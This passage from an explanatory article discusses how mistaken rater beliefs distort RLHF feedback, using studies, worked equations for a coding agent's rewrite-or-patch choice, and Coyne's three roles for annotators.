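In their user study, a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could use an umbrella to stay dry, but might then spill the coffee. One group rated a robot on wheels and another rated a humanoid robot, with 12 usable participants in each. Before showing any runs, the experimenters asked participants how likely the robot was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella, and how much they minded the robot getting wet.

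People expected more spills from the humanoid (3.58 on a five-point scale, against 2.92 for the wheeled robot), although the experimenters had made it less likely to spill. They also cared more about keeping it dry (3.67 against 2.83). The algorithm correctly inferred from the ratings alone that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet. A version that assumed people's beliefs were accurate inferred the opposite. The result is encouraging, but it depends on a difference between two small groups and on only seven runs per robot.

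#### Beliefs about what already happened

Lang and Forré apply the same idea to raters who misread a run. In their version, the formula's "outcomes" are the features that the rater believes the run had. If a rater approves of the simulated robot hand because it seemed to grasp the ball, the algorithm should credit the approval to grasping, even though the hand only hovered in front of the ball.

Even a perfect model of these beliefs may leave some values unclear. If raters believe that every grasp they see is both firm and gentle, their feedback can't show which quality they like. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs vary enough across the runs to separate every combination of features that can occur. Their work is purely theoretical. They accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to approximate them.

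### One choice, two explanations

All these methods face an identification problem because different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same feedback. Gong and Zhang concede that their solution isn't unique and depends on assumptions built into the method.

Let g be how much better a finished rewrite is than the patch, h how much worse a botched one is, and b the believed chance of finishing. The rewrite's lead over the patch is then

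lead = b × g − (1 − b) × h

If raters choose the rewrite 98% of the time, its lead is about 4 points. A lead of that size fits both the optimistic raters (b = 90%, g = 6, h = 14) and the accurate ones from the earlier example who badly want clean code (b = 60%, g = 16, h = 14). But developers should train the agent to patch for the first group and to rewrite for the second.

Asking raters for their beliefs can help to separate these explanations. Suppose they say 90% for this rewrite and 50% for a second one, where success and failure matter just as much. They choose the second rewrite over its patch only 2% of the time, a lead of about −4. The developers now have two equations:

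0.9g − 0.1h = 4

0.5g − 0.5h = −4

The only solution is g = 6 and h = 14. With the measured 60%, the lead becomes 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 14 = −2, so the algorithm can favour the patch even though nearly all the raters chose the rewrite.

This method assumes that raters act on the beliefs they report, but players in the laboratory games described earlier often didn't. If raters act on 90% but report 80%, the same equations give g = 9.3 and h = 17.3. The inferred break-even point then falls from 70% to 65%, which would reverse the decision for an agent that finishes 67% of its rewrites. Developers should therefore use more than two jobs to check whether one set of values fits all the choices. Gong and Zhang used people's stated beliefs only to check their results, and nobody seems to have published a test of using such beliefs to train a language model.

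### Changing what raters compare

Raters don't need to predict an outcome if they can see it before giving feedback. *RLHS* (2025) proposes this approach for chatbots that advise people on decisions such as what to buy. An AI model simulates the result of the decision, for instance whether the product meets the buyer's needs, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing it. However, an overoptimistic simulator could mislead evaluators just as their own beliefs would have.

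Developers of a coding agent can show raters real endings, which takes up to two hours of agent time per run. But if each comparison shows one completed run of each option, raters will prefer the rewrite whenever it succeeds, which is about 60% of the time. A model that learns to score openings from these choices will score the rewrite ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4 points, above the patch, although it is worth 2 points less. Each comparison records which run won but not by how much, so a success that is 6 points better counts as much as a failure that is 14 points worse.

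Scoring completed runs instead of openings avoids part of this problem, because reinforcement learning can then average over successes and failures. However, raters will almost always prefer a working patch to a botched rewrite, whether the botched rewrite loses 10 points or 30. Developers therefore can't learn much from these choices about the size of the loss, which they need to know to find the break-even point.

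Raters' beliefs about the future also don't affect a comparison when both stretches of behavior end in the same situation. Marklund and Van Roy found that such comparisons speed up learning. Two routes to identical code would qualify, but a rewrite and a patch would not because they leave different code behind.

#### Asking for values and supplying the probability

The most direct solution is to ask raters what each result is worth and take the probability from the test log. In the running example, raters supply the 10, −10 and 4, and the developers supply the 60%, so an attempt at the rewrite is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. The developers therefore record a 2-point preference for the patch, which is worth 4, without using the raters' 90% estimate.

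Raters who find points hard to use could instead answer the question "How often would the agent have to finish a rewrite for it to be as good a choice as the patch?" With these values, the answer should be 70%. The answer doesn't depend on the units, and it also reflects the rater's attitude to risk.

Developers can reuse the raters' values when the agent changes. If version 13 finishes 75% of its rewrites, an attempt is worth 5, and the preference switches to the rewrite without anyone briefing the raters again. Raters' disagreements about values still affect the result, since one rater may value a finished rewrite at 20 and another at 10.

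The method needs a short list of outcomes that raters can judge separately. Real rewrites may be half-finished, correct but unreadable, or fine until the next update, and each outcome needs both a value and a probability. Mistakes in the probability also affect every comparison. If the agent finishes 80% of small rewrites and 40% of large ones, using 60% for both will favour the patch in every case, although the small rewrites are worth 6.

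### Should developers shape raters' beliefs at all?

Whether developers should correct raters' beliefs or work around them depends on why they asked for the raters' judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for that judgment.

In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge. OpenAI described its InstructGPT project this way, as "aligning to our preferences", and chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. In the *evidence* role, raters give designers information they lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. In the *authority* role, a random and representative group has some right to decide how the model behaves, and the designers agree to respect its decisions.

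Correcting raters' beliefs is easy to justify in the extension role, since designers can overrule raters anyway. In the evidence role, it depends on what developers want to learn. Developers who have run the agent 200 times know its success rate better than the raters do, so they have little reason to rely on the raters' guesses. But if they want to know whether the public expects too much of the agent, they need the raters' uncorrected estimate of a 90% success rate, and briefing the raters first would destroy that evidence.

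When raters have the authority role, Coyne argues that designers suppress their independence by selecting them for agreement, calibrating them with worked examples or overriding them. A strict reading would count against much of the training described earlier. However, raters who are told that the agent finishes 60% of its rewrites can still decide for themselves how bad a botched one is, which they can't do if a worked example ends with "the patch is the right choice".

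A briefing can bias raters even if every statement in it is true. One that spends ten minutes on botched rewrites and none on the benefits of clean code would push raters towards the patch, much as a misleading selection of runs would. When raters are supposed to have authority, someone independent of the developers should check the briefing, and raters should be able to ask for other information.

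Correcting for raters' beliefs in the algorithm is not necessarily more respectful of the raters. In the two-equation example, 98% of raters chose the rewrite, but the developers trained the agent to patch. Raters with real authority could fairly say the developers overrode them, unless they had agreed beforehand to how the developers would use their answers. Asking for values separately makes it clear who decided what, because the raters' values of 10, −10 and 4 are recorded beside the developers' estimate of 60%.

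This also fits Coyne's main recommendation to split annotation into separate questions and choose the raters' role for each. The success rate is a factual question that developers can answer by testing. If the agent works only on the company's own code, it may be up to the company to judge how bad a botched rewrite would be, but if failures would affect the public, a wider group has a stronger claim to decide.

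### Which approach to use

| Situation | Approach to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The result is visible, or cheap to produce | Compare completed runs, and score the runs rather than their openings | Agent time, and little information about how bad a failure is |
| There are a few clear results and a measured success rate | Ask for values and supply the probability | An error in the success rate affects every comparison |
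| The results are too varied to list | Brief raters on the success rate for each kind of work | Some raters won't change their beliefs |
| The comparisons already exist | Ask the same raters, or others from the same pool, for their beliefs and correct for them in the algorithm | Beliefs may have changed since the comparisons, and the answer depends on the assumed formula |
| Most of what matters happens inside the stretch | Teach a rule or change the question, after a pilot | Fatigue, and unexpected effects of the wording |
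| Raters misread what the agent did | Show a fuller log or another view, and model their beliefs only if that is impossible | Nobody has a practical model of these beliefs yet |

Developers can combine these approaches within a project. For the coding agent, they could use the raters' values and the measured success rate to decide between rewriting and patching, and use ordinary comparisons of finished code to learn what raters consider readable.
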